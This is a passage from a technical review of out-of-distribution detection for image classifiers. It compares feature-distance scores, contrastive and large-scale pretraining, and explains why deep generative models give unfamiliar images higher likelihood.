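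Ren and colleagues fitted a one-layer flow of this kind to the features of a CIFAR-100 network, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. Scoring each input by its highest class density gave an AUROC of 76.1%, against 74.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. Dividing by the density of a background flow fitted to all the classes raised it to 78.3%, but RMD, which makes the same correction with Gaussians, had reached 81.0%. The flow's greater flexibility therefore helped a little without the background model and hurt with it, perhaps because the flow overfitted to the few images in each class. This is one small test on one pair of datasets, and deeper flows might do better. Fitting a flow to features rather than pixels avoids modeling every detail of an image, but it can't restore information the classifier has discarded.

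### Training on a single domain

A classifier trained only on tissue slides can predict their labels without representing the fact that they are tissue slides. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that such a classifier must lose this information. Their theorem assumes that an input's class features and domain features are independent of each other, and that training keeps only the information needed to predict the label. Under these assumptions the domain features disappear, but the second assumption nearly assumes the conclusion, and ordinary training doesn't discard information so thoroughly.

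The experiments are more informative. They cover 11 datasets, including satellite images, playing cards and colon tissue. Yang, Kar and colleagues held out a third of the classes in each as near-OOD inputs and used images from other domains, such as digits and chest X-rays, as far-OOD inputs. They repeated this with five different choices of held-out classes. The figures below are average FPR95 values, without the rock dataset, which they treat as an outlier. All of them use DINOv2, an image network pretrained without labels:

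| Score | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| KNN, before fine-tuning | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| KNN, after fine-tuning | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Mahalanobis, after fine-tuning | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| Top softmax probability, after fine-tuning | 65.4% | 43.0% |
| KNN before fine-tuning as a filter, then KNN after it | 65.2% | 3.2% |

The first two rows are the best evidence, because they compare the same network and score before and after fine-tuning. Learning the classes of a single domain helped KNN detect new classes from that domain but made it much worse at detecting inputs from other domains. The filter in the last row recovers most of the loss by rejecting any input that is farther from the training data, in the original features, than 99% of the training images are.

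Even so, the fine-tuned features kept much of the information that separates the domains, since the Mahalanobis distance on them still had an AUROC of 93.4% on other domains. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the lost information directly. They also overstate the failure in their abstract, which gives an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits for a network trained on medical images. In their detailed results, 53% is the average over eight outside datasets for the top softmax probability of a ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue. The same score has an FPR95 of 38.2% on digits, and the Mahalanobis distance averages 12.5% on the same network.

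### Losses that tighten the classes

Some training methods deliberately pull the features of each class together. CenterLoss, for instance, penalizes the distance between each feature vector and its class center. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it. The average AUROC over three OOD sets was 93.7% with CenterLoss and 94.8% without, although CenterLoss made the classes more compact and slightly raised accuracy.

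The evidence for harm is weak. Each figure comes from a single run, all with the same random seed. When Ray repeated the CenterLoss version with five seeds, its average ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, so chance could explain much of the gap. The final score also reflects more than distance, because a small network computes it from the Mahalanobis distance, the similarity to the class means and the softmax entropy. Ray trained that network on house numbers and random noise, which are two of the three kinds of test input.

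The remaining test, on CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to CIFAR-10, is more suggestive. The AUROC was 90.8% without CenterLoss and 89.6% with it, and the standard deviation across seeds was 0.4 points, but the higher figure comes from a single run. Compact classes are not always a disadvantage, since supervised contrastive training helped both KNN and the Mahalanobis distance in Sun and colleagues' tests.

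## Pretrained and self-supervised features

Changing how a network learns its features can improve detection more than changing the score. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, replacing the Mahalanobis distance with RMD raised one network's AUROC by about six points. Changing the network while keeping the Mahalanobis distance makes a much larger difference. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) reports an AUROC of 55.3% for a ResNet-50 classifier trained only on CIFAR-100. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reports 96.2% for a transformer pretrained on a far larger collection of photographs.

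That first stage is called pretraining. It can use labels or be self-supervised, meaning that the training task comes from the data themselves.

### Learning by comparing images

Contrastive learning is a self-supervised method that trains a network to match two altered copies of the same image:

1. Take a batch of N images and make two copies of each, altered by random cropping, flipping and color changes.
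2. Compute the feature vector of each copy, pass it through a small extra network, and L2-normalize the result. Call it u.
3. For copy i, whose partner is copy j, compute the loss −log( exp(uᵢᵀuⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢᵀuₖ/τ) ), where the sum covers every copy in the batch except i. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity.
4. Change the network's weights to lower the average loss, and repeat with new batches.

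For example, a batch of three images gives six copies, so each copy has one partner and four others. If τ is 0.5 and the cosine with each of the four others is 0.1, raising the cosine with the partner from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 1.03 to 0.59. The loss also falls if the cosines with the four others decrease.

Training a classifier doesn't encourage it to keep features that don't separate its classes. Contrastive training encourages a network to keep any feature that helps tell one image from another, provided the feature survives the alterations made to the training images. A network trained this way on cats and trucks might therefore represent the shape of a muzzle, which could later help identify a dog as unfamiliar. It may still discard whatever the alterations change, such as exact color.

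### SSD and CSI

SSD trains a network contrastively on the ID images alone, without labels. It then fits a single Gaussian to the normalized features and scores new images by Mahalanobis distance. The method allows several clusters, but one worked best with the features of the last block.

With CIFAR-10 as the training set, SSD had an AUROC of 99.6% on SVHN and 90.6% on CIFAR-100, the same as the Mahalanobis distance on a classifier trained with labels. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, SSD had 69.6%, compared with the classifier's 55.3%. Across the 23 dataset pairs that Sehwag and colleagues list, the contrastive features did better in 15 and worse in five.

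This comparison is unfair to the classifier because it uses the same score for both methods. The classifier's top softmax probability reached 78.0% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, well above SSD's 69.6%. Training with labels had therefore given the network information useful for detection that the Mahalanobis distance did not capture. SSD also did worse than guessing on ImageNet-O, with 45.2% against the classifier's 75.5%.

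Adding 10,000 unlabeled images to the 5,000 training images of STL-10 raised SSD's AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 94.7% to 99.4%.

Besides the usual altered copies of each image, *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) makes copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The rotated copies stand in for unfamiliar inputs, so the method treats them as different images and trains the network to push them away from the original. A small classifier also learns to recognize how an image was rotated.

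The basic score multiplies similarity by length:

s(x) = maxₘ cos(z(xₘ), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖,

where z is the feature vector and the maximum is over the training images xₘ. A large value means that the input is familiar. Length counts because contrastive training tends to lengthen the vectors of familiar images. With a best cosine of 0.9, a vector of length 20 scores 18 and one of length 10 scores 9. CSI computes this score at all four rotations, comparing the input with training images rotated by the same angle. It adds the results, after rescaling, to the output of the rotation classifier.

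The main test used one CIFAR-10 class at a time as in-distribution and the other nine as out-of-distribution. Plain contrastive training reached an average AUROC of 87.9%. Treating rotated copies as the same image lowered this to 76.5%, while treating them as different images, as the full method does, raised it to 94.3%. The best earlier method reached 90.1%.

CSI's better detection did not come from features that were better for classification. A linear classifier was 90.2% accurate when trained on CSI's features and 90.5% accurate when trained on features from plain contrastive training.

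The best alteration depends on the data. A photograph of a texture has no right way up, so rotating it doesn't make it look unfamiliar. On such images, using rotation in CSI made detection worse, and adding random noise worked better. An operator who picks the alteration is therefore guessing what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

### Large pretrained transformers

Both methods learned only from ID images or a modest number of similar ones. Fort and colleagues instead started from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned all their weights on CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10, and used the Mahalanobis distance as the score. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where they put the previous best AUROC at about 85%, they found:

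| Network | Accuracy | Mahalanobis AUROC | Top softmax AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| BiT, wider ResNet-101 | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Vision transformer with ResNet front end | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Vision transformer, stopped early | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% |

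Classification accuracy doesn't explain the differences. The larger BiT network was slightly more accurate than the plain vision transformer, but its AUROC was more than five points lower. The transformer's attention mechanism isn't essential either, because MLP-Mixer has no attention and its AUROC was within a point of the transformer's. The last two rows compare networks of about equal accuracy and suggest that using labels in pretraining raised AUROC by about four points.

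Fine-tuning contributed much of the result. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a similar transformer on CIFAR-100, its AUROC rose by 27 points with the Mahalanobis distance and by 13 with RMD. RMD already cancels the noise from uninformative directions, so its gain probably has another cause, which a plot by Fort and colleagues suggests is better-separated clusters. Before fine-tuning, the transformer's features separated sunflowers, turtles and the unfamiliar cars, but the distance did not distinguish the cars from the known classes. After fine-tuning, the known classes formed tight clusters and the cars had large distances.

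Some of the remaining errors came from faults in the test. The CIFAR-10 images that the detector scored as most familiar included a fox labeled as a cat and a kangaroo labeled as a deer, followed by vans that resembled CIFAR-100's buses.

The other headline result is less reliable. For bacterial DNA, Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer to fill in masked letters and then fine-tuned it on the ten known classes. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an earlier network without pretraining. But they chose when to stop training using validation data that included OOD sequences. Ren and colleagues found that the AUROC peaked at 77.5% early in fine-tuning, when the classifier was only 84.0% accurate on test sequences, and fell to 55.9% by the end.

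### Frozen encoders, and when fine-tuning helps

A frozen encoder is a pretrained network whose weights the user leaves unchanged. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared six frozen encoders with ImageNet as the ID data. Three had learned from images alone. The other three, including CLIP and SigLIP, had learned to match images with captions, and the comparison used the best of four scores for each of them. DINOv2 with the plain KNN distance did best, with an average FPR95 of 29.3% over four OOD sets, compared with 54.2% for SigLIP.

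They also report 8.9% for DINOv2 on NINCO and ImageNet-O, which they describe as harder sets. This is surprisingly low, since Müller and Hein's 44 models averaged 42.9% on NINCO even with normalized features.

Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet raised its accuracy from 81.7% to 86.0% but barely changed the average KNN result:

| OOD set | FPR95, frozen | FPR95, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 3.0% | 5.7% |
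| Places | 42.8% | 43.3% |
| SUN | 36.0% | 36.4% |
| Textures | 35.3% | 28.0% |
| Average | 29.3% | 28.3% |

Zhao and colleagues describe this as a loss of performance because three of the four sets got worse. But two of those changes are under half a point, and the gain on textures outweighs all three. The average AUROC did fall, from 92.7% to 92.2%, but it is safer to conclude that ordinary fine-tuning made little difference here.

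A more elaborate fine-tuning method did help. Zhao and colleagues replaced the last transformer block with several copies, called experts, each responsible for a group of similar classes. A router sends each image to one expert, which learns to tell its own classes apart and to label images from all other groups as "other". This lowered the average FPR95 to 22.6%. They then added training images made by blending pairs of photographs, with milder blending for classes the network already recognized well. This lowered the average to 17.0%.

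Fine-tuning raised the AUROC by 27 points on CIFAR-100 but barely changed it on ImageNet, likely partly because the starting features differed. Frozen DINOv2 features already separated ImageNet's classes well, whereas the transformer in Ren and colleagues' test needed fine-tuning before distances on tiny CIFAR images were very informative. The choice of score may also matter, since the Mahalanobis distance gained twice as much as RMD, and the ImageNet test used KNN.

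The kind of OOD input also matters. When Yang, Kar and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on single domains such as tissue slides, KNN got better at detecting new classes from the same domain and much worse at detecting other domains. CIFAR-10 contains new classes in the same style, so fine-tuning should help detect it. The network, data and score all differ across these studies, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes.

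Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights, is a compromise. *X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach balances classification accuracy and detection.

### Which layers to use

A network's early layers can retain evidence that an input is unfamiliar, even when later layers lose it. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish two conditions on chest X-rays and pasted gray squares onto test images. The Mahalanobis distance detected the squares more easily in earlier layers. A square changes the image's appearance without necessarily changing the features that separate the two conditions.

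For new kinds of objects, however, *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) found that the last layer was best, with rare exceptions. It tested single layers of seven kinds of pretrained image model by feeding each layer's features into the model's own final stage, as if they had come from the last layer, and measuring confidence in the resulting prediction.

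Averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers, always including the last, lowered the FPR95 of most models. CLIP improved the most, while classifiers trained with labels barely improved, apparently because CLIP's layers differ more from one another while still tending to agree on the predicted class. The best combination of layers depended on the ID dataset.

To choose layers without OOD examples, Meza De la Jara and colleagues plot a histogram of the combined scores of ID images for each candidate set of layers. They keep the set whose histogram has the lowest entropy, meaning the most tightly bunched scores. For one CLIP model with ImageNet as the ID data, this lowered the average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%, but FPR95 on SUN rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. Bunched ID scores are useful only if OOD scores fall elsewhere, which the rule doesn't measure because it uses only ID images. All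 these results concern confidence scores and may not carry over to distances.

X-Mahalanobis, by Wei and colleagues, combines feature vectors from different layers using calculated importance weights, then measures one Mahalanobis distance in the combined space. Lee and colleagues instead measured a distance for each layer and added them up.

Another option is to stay with the last layer and measure something else in it. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, do this for medical images:

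1. Collect the ID images' features z from a frozen encoder, without class labels.
2. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each vector to 128 numbers and reconstructs it as ẑ.
3. Compute the residuals r = z − ẑ of the ID images and their covariance matrix Σ.
4. Score a new image by rᵀΣ⁻¹r.

The residual is the part of the feature vector that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce. Some directions are always hard to reproduce, so a large residual there means little. Dividing by the variance gives more weight to directions that the autoencoder normally gets right. In a test on tissue images, the OOD residuals stood out more in these low-variance directions.

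The average AUROC over five datasets was 86.0%, compared with 81.6% when the score was simply the length of the residual, so the covariance is important. The gain over existing detectors was small, since Mahalanobis++ had 85.3%. Di Salvo and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but their test counts three runs on each dataset, and Mahalanobis++ gives identical results every time.

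MaRS also works better on features taken before the encoder's final normalization layer. Müller and Hein found that L2 normalization helps the ordinary Mahalanobis distance across many kinds of pretraining, but the two findings are compatible because MaRS relies on differences in variance that normalization can reduce.

Performance depended far more on the task than on the choice between these two scores. MaRS had an AUROC of 93.4% on tissue images from different scanners, but only 59.2% when separating one broad group of skin lesions from another.

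### When pretraining has already covered the "unfamiliar" classes

ImageNet-21k contains many pictures of cats, trucks and airplanes, so a transformer pretrained on it has already learned from labeled examples of the kinds of objects that count as unfamiliar in the CIFAR-10 test. This raises the objection that the detector isn't recognizing anything new.

The objection holds for the encoder, but a detector also has a reference set, the ID examples from which it computes its means, covariance or stored neighbors. An input can differ from everything in the reference set even if the encoder was trained on many similar inputs. With a frozen encoder, changing the reference set changes which inputs count as unfamiliar, even though the feature vectors stay the same.

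In Ren and colleagues' tests of a frozen vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 67.2% when CIFAR-100 was the reference set. With the two datasets swapped, it detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 84.9%. The encoder stayed the same, but each dataset counted as familiar in one test and unfamiliar in the other, so the score can't be measuring whether the encoder had seen similar images before.

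Fort and colleagues tested CLIP, which can compare an image with written class names. Given only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, CLIP detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 69.5%. Adding the names of the CIFAR-10 classes raised this to 94.7%. The encoder's features already separated the two datasets, but the CIFAR-100 names alone were not enough to locate the boundary accurately.

People also rely on prior knowledge to tell whether an image falls outside a given set of classes. One member of Fort's team sorted 3,780 images by whether they belonged to a CIFAR-10 class, with an average AUROC of 95.9%. This person already knew the objects and only had to check whether each one belonged to one of the ten classes.

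This is the right task for many uses, and overlap with the pretraining data is then an advantage. For example, a company that sorts photographs of its own products wants to reject a picture of a cat, even if the encoder has seen many cats.

Pretraining could also give a detector an unfair advantage in a benchmark if the encoder had seen more of the OOD classes than of the ID ones, or the reverse. A test by Zhao and colleagues makes this unlikely. From Open Images, a large collection of labeled photographs, they drew 1,000 classes at random as ID and another 1,000 as OOD, so there is no reason to expect the encoder to have seen more of one group than the other. DINOv2 with KNN had an FPR95 of 8.2%, and 17.2% on OOD classes chosen for their similarity to the ID ones.

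But that test is weak evidence about inputs that are also new to the encoder, because DINOv2's training data may have included both groups. The encoder may have no features that separate a new kind of object from a known one, which would produce the feature collapse described earlier. Results in *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) suggest that the features of an unfamiliar object can resemble a weaker version of those of a known class. The paper breaks down the features of a pretrained vision transformer into many components, only a few of which are active for any image. Photographs of unfamiliar plants that the network mislabeled as "plant pot" activated the components typical of plant pots, but more weakly than real plant pots did.

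The DNA experiments come closest to testing inputs that are new to both the encoder and the reference set, because the 60 OOD test classes were absent from pretraining. In Ren and colleagues' results, pretraining and fine-tuning raised RMD's AUROC by only three points over training from scratch, compared with twelve points on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. This difference is consistent with part of the gain on images coming from having seen the OOD classes during pretraining. But DNA differs from photographs in many other ways, and its pretraining set was much narrower. A cleaner test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical image encoders, one with the OOD classes and one without, and compare the same detector on both.

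## Generative models that give unfamiliar images higher likelihood

A detector built on a classifier's features can't recover what the classifier has discarded. A generative model avoids this problem in principle, because it learns a probability density over whole images, without labels that would train it to ignore some of their content.

*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) proposed using such a density to flag novel inputs and tested the idea on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes the rule as classifying an input as familiar if its density exceeds a threshold. For images, the rule needs a model that can compute a density over thousands of pixel values.

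### How the models compute a likelihood

Normalizing flows work on whole images as well as on features. If the network f turns an image x into a vector of Gaussian noise z = f(x), the log-likelihood of the image is

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where p_Z is the density of the noise. The second term is the volume term. It contains the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives of f, which measures how much f expands a small region around x. In one dimension, suppose f(x) = 2x and the noise is a standard Gaussian, whose density at 0 is 0.40. A short interval around x = 0 maps to an interval twice as long, which holds twice as much probability, so the density at x = 0 is 0.80.

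Computing the determinant of an arbitrary 3,072 × 3,072 matrix for every image would be slow, so the flows RealNVP and Glow use coupling layers. A coupling layer leaves some values unchanged and feeds them to a neural network, which computes how to scale and shift the others. The layer's log-determinant is then the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

An autoregressive model predicts each value from those before it and multiplies the probabilities:

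p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The PixelCNN model from *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) goes through an image row by row and predicts each pixel's red, green and blue values in turn, using a softmax over the 256 possible levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its log-likelihood is the sum of 3,072 log probabilities.

Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower score means a higher likelihood. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 levels scores 8, and the best model of van den Oord and colleagues scored 3.00 on CIFAR-10. The score is also the average number of bits per value that a lossless compression scheme based on the model would need.

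A flow computes a density rather than a probability, and because pixel values are whole numbers, it could make that density arbitrarily high by putting narrow spikes on them. The usual remedy, explained in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015), is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every value. The flow's average log density on the noisy images then can't exceed the average log probability of a corresponding model of the original whole-number images.

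### The 2018 result

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on FashionMNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. They then scored house numbers from SVHN with the first model and handwritten digits from MNIST with the second. The figures are bits per dimension:

| Training set | Its training images | Its test images | Unfamiliar images |
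|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than their own training images. The gap between the CIFAR-10 test images and SVHN was 1.075 bits for each of an image's 3,072 values, or about 3,300 bits per image. A typical SVHN house number therefore has a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Nearly the whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted, so a few outliers could not explain the gap.

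The same thing happened with other datasets. Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, gave SVHN a higher likelihood than the portraits. When Glow was trained on ImageNet, its likelihoods were much higher for SVHN than for ImageNet, and slightly higher for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. RealNVP behaved like Glow. PixelCNN also failed on both pairs in the table, as did a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image as a random vector and computes a lower bound on the image's likelihood.

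The models still gave some unfamiliar inputs low likelihood. For the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, random pixels scored 15.8 bits per dimension, almost twice what uniform guessing would need. But a solid gray image scored only 0.589, which made it far more likely than any of the datasets.

The failure also depends on which dataset in a pair the model is trained on. A Glow model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, as a detector needs, and one trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST. Flagging high-likelihood inputs instead would therefore make the detector fail in these cases.

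Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, found the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result independently, also with Glow, and proposed a score based on an ensemble. Newer models have not removed the problem. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, repeated the test with continuous flows, which move noise gradually toward the data along a learned velocity field. These are the AUROCs when low likelihood marks an input as unfamiliar:

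| Training set | OOD set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9% |

Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, also treats the problem as unsolved for flows. Li and colleagues report that a Diffusion Transformer, a newer kind of image generator, can fail badly too when its training loss is used as the score.

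### Volume, training time and ensembles

Nalisnick and colleagues first looked for the cause in the two terms of the flow's likelihood. The noise density was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but the volume term was much higher for SVHN and outweighed that difference.

One test of whether the volume term was responsible used a version of Glow whose coupling layers only shift values and never scale them. The volume term is then the same for every image and can't affect the ranking. This constant-volume Glow still gave SVHN a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 training images, so the failure doesn't require the volume term.

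Stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models trained from different starting weights left the gap almost unchanged.

### Deriving the gap from variance

Nalisnick and colleagues then approximated the size of the gap. Write ℓ(x) for the model's log-likelihood, and expand it to second order around a point x₀:

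ℓ(x) ≈ ℓ(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀).

Here g is the gradient at x₀ and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the log-likelihood curves. Now average this expression over the OOD images and over the ID images, and subtract. The constant ℓ(x₀) cancels. If both datasets have mean x₀, the gradient term averages to zero. The average of the last term is ½ tr(HΣ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the dataset and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This leaves

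average ℓ (OOD) − average ℓ (ID) ≈ ½ tr(H(Σ_OOD − Σ_ID)).

In one dimension, this is half the curvature times the difference in variance. The curvature of the log-likelihood is negative near a peak. If the OOD data vary less than the ID data, the difference in variance is negative too, so the product is positive and the OOD data have the higher average likelihood.

For the constant-volume Glow with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, the approximation becomes

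(1/2σ²) · (12.3 a₁ + 6.5 a₂ + 14.5 a₃),

with one term for each color channel. The variance of the noise is σ², and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are squares of numbers computed from the network's weights, so they can't be negative. The other numbers come from the data. In the first channel, for example, the pixel variances add up to 61.9 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6 for SVHN, a difference of 12.3. The gap favors SVHN whatever the weights are, which would explain why ensembles and different amounts of training made no difference.

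Nalisnick and colleagues say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller variance. The difference in variance also explains the asymmetry, since its sign changes when the datasets are swapped. ImageNet has the largest variance of the datasets they compared, and the model trained on it gave all the others a higher likelihood. They also tested this by reducing the contrast of images, moving every pixel toward middle gray, and the likelihood rose for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

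### Failure with a perfect density

The same reasoning applies to a model that fits its data perfectly. Suppose the ID data come from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, and the model is exactly that Gaussian. Its log density is −½‖x‖² plus a constant. The squared length ‖x‖² averages 1,000 for the model's own samples. Samples with half the standard deviation have a quarter of the variance, so their squared length averages 250. Their log density is therefore higher on average by

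½ (1,000 − 250) = 375 nats,

where a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm. The second-order formula gives the same number, and here it is exact because the log density is itself quadratic.

The log densities of the two groups barely overlap, with a standard deviation of about 22 nats among the model's own samples and about 6 among the narrower ones. A detector that flags low density would therefore have an AUROC of almost zero. In one dimension, the average gap is only 0.375 nats and the AUROC is about 30%. A model fitted to the narrower data would instead give the wider samples log densities 1,500 nats below those of its own samples.

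Better training or more data could not fix this, because the model already has the true density. The model almost never produces points like the narrower samples, because they occupy so little volume. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) bases a different test on this fact.

A model that fits the ID data perfectly may not be the best detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, the ID data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and the OOD data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring with the true ID density wrongly marks values far below zero as unfamiliar and gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the model's mean farther to the left worsens the fit but raises the AUROC toward 92.1%, because the score then ranks larger values as less familiar.

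A similar conflict appeared in real features. Blending the covariances of Gaussians fitted to ImageNet features with the identity matrix worsened the fit but steadily improved detection. Among RealNVP models of different sizes trained on CelebA, those with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10.

### What the variance account leaves out

The derivation for Glow rests on strong assumptions. Its second-order expansion is accurate only near the average image x₀, and most photographs are far from it. The means of the two datasets are only roughly equal, differing by up to 38 levels out of 256. The calculation also treats the shifts in the coupling layers as fixed, although a neural network computes them from the image.

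The assumption that matters most is probably that different pixels are uncorrelated. Suppose an image has just two pixels, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their sum and difference, scaled to unit length, then have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Now take unfamiliar images whose pixels have variance 0.5 and no correlation. Each pixel varies less than before, but the difference between pixels varies five times as much. Under a Gaussian fitted to the first set, the average gap is

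−½ (0.5/1.9 + 0.5/0.1 − 2) ≈ −1.6 nats,

so the unfamiliar images are less likely. Smaller variance at every pixel is therefore not enough.

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, raise the same objection using the example of a ball in the hole of a ring. The ball has the same mean as the ring and a smaller variance, but the two do not overlap. Just and Ghosal also find that a small network can tell CIFAR-10 from SVHN with over 95% accuracy on each, so these datasets hardly overlap either.

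Correlations seem to matter in real data as well. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) fitted a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to each training set. The Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 77% against CelebA, and the one fitted to CelebA had an AUROC of 72% against CIFAR-10. If pixel variance alone determined the ranking, one of these should have been below 50%. But the Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of only 2% against SVHN, so even this simple model reproduces the failure of the deep ones.

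Just and Ghosal report the opposite result for the same kind of model and the same pair of datasets, with an AUROC of 100%. Their average log-likelihoods were 5,060 for CIFAR-10 and −199,300 for SVHN. Under a Gaussian, this gap means that the average squared Mahalanobis distance is over 400,000 greater for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, where it should be only about 3,000. Smooth photographs of house numbers are unlikely to produce such distances unless the two datasets were prepared differently, for instance with their color values in a different order. That would explain the conflicting results, but nobody has confirmed it.

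The network's design also affects how images rank by likelihood. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) showed that a flow can give one dataset a high likelihood and another a low one if trained explicitly to do so. Ordinary training on in-distribution images alone does not produce this separation. In a RealNVP trained on clothing, narrowing the networks inside the coupling layers improved the detection of digits. This change did not alter either dataset's pixel variance, so variance can't be the whole explanation.

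They attribute the problem to coupling layers, which achieve a high likelihood by predicting some pixels accurately from others. Neighboring pixels have similar colors in most images, so a network that has learned this from images of clothing can also predict the pixels of a digit. This fits the finding in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) that simpler images tend to have higher likelihoods.

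*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) instead attributes the higher likelihoods to models that can't represent the true distribution. For example, a single Gaussian fitted to two separate clusters has its highest density in the gap between them. Image models surely have errors of this kind too, and the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian shows only that a detector can fail without them.

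## Image complexity as the explanation, and corrections based on it

Generative models tend to give simple images high likelihood, which is a broader explanation than pixel variance. Entropy, the information-theoretic measure of how unpredictable a source's data are, makes this explanation more precise.

### An identity for the average likelihood

Let p be the model and q the source of the images that it scores. The average log-likelihood of those images is

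average of log p(x) over q = −H(q) − KL(q‖p).

H(q) is the entropy of q, the average of −log q(x). KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)). It is zero if the model p matches q and grows the more they differ. The identity follows from writing log p(x) as log q(x) − log(q(x)/p(x)) and averaging.

Training can reduce only the divergence, because the entropy does not depend on the model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, point out that the entropy still matters when comparing two datasets. OOD data get a higher average likelihood than ID data whenever their lower entropy more than offsets their larger divergence.

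The 1,000-dimensional Gaussian from the previous section shows how this can happen. Samples with half the model's standard deviation have an entropy 1,000 × log 2 ≈ 693 nats lower than the model's own samples. Their divergence from the model is about 318 nats, compared with zero for the model's own samples. Their average log-likelihood is therefore higher by 693 − 318 = 375 nats, despite the divergence.

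A higher average log-likelihood for OOD inputs does not by itself mean that most pairs of OOD and ID inputs are ranked wrongly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that a random OOD input has a higher log-likelihood than a random ID input with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ², where μ is the difference between the two average log-likelihoods and σ² is the sum of the two variances. In the Gaussian example, this probability is at least 99.6%.

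The identity holds for every model, so it can't explain why the divergence isn't larger. If ID and OOD images never overlapped and the model were perfect, the divergence would be infinite and every OOD image would have a likelihood of zero. Real models don't behave this way, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor model fit may be part of the problem. They didn't measure the two terms on real images, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

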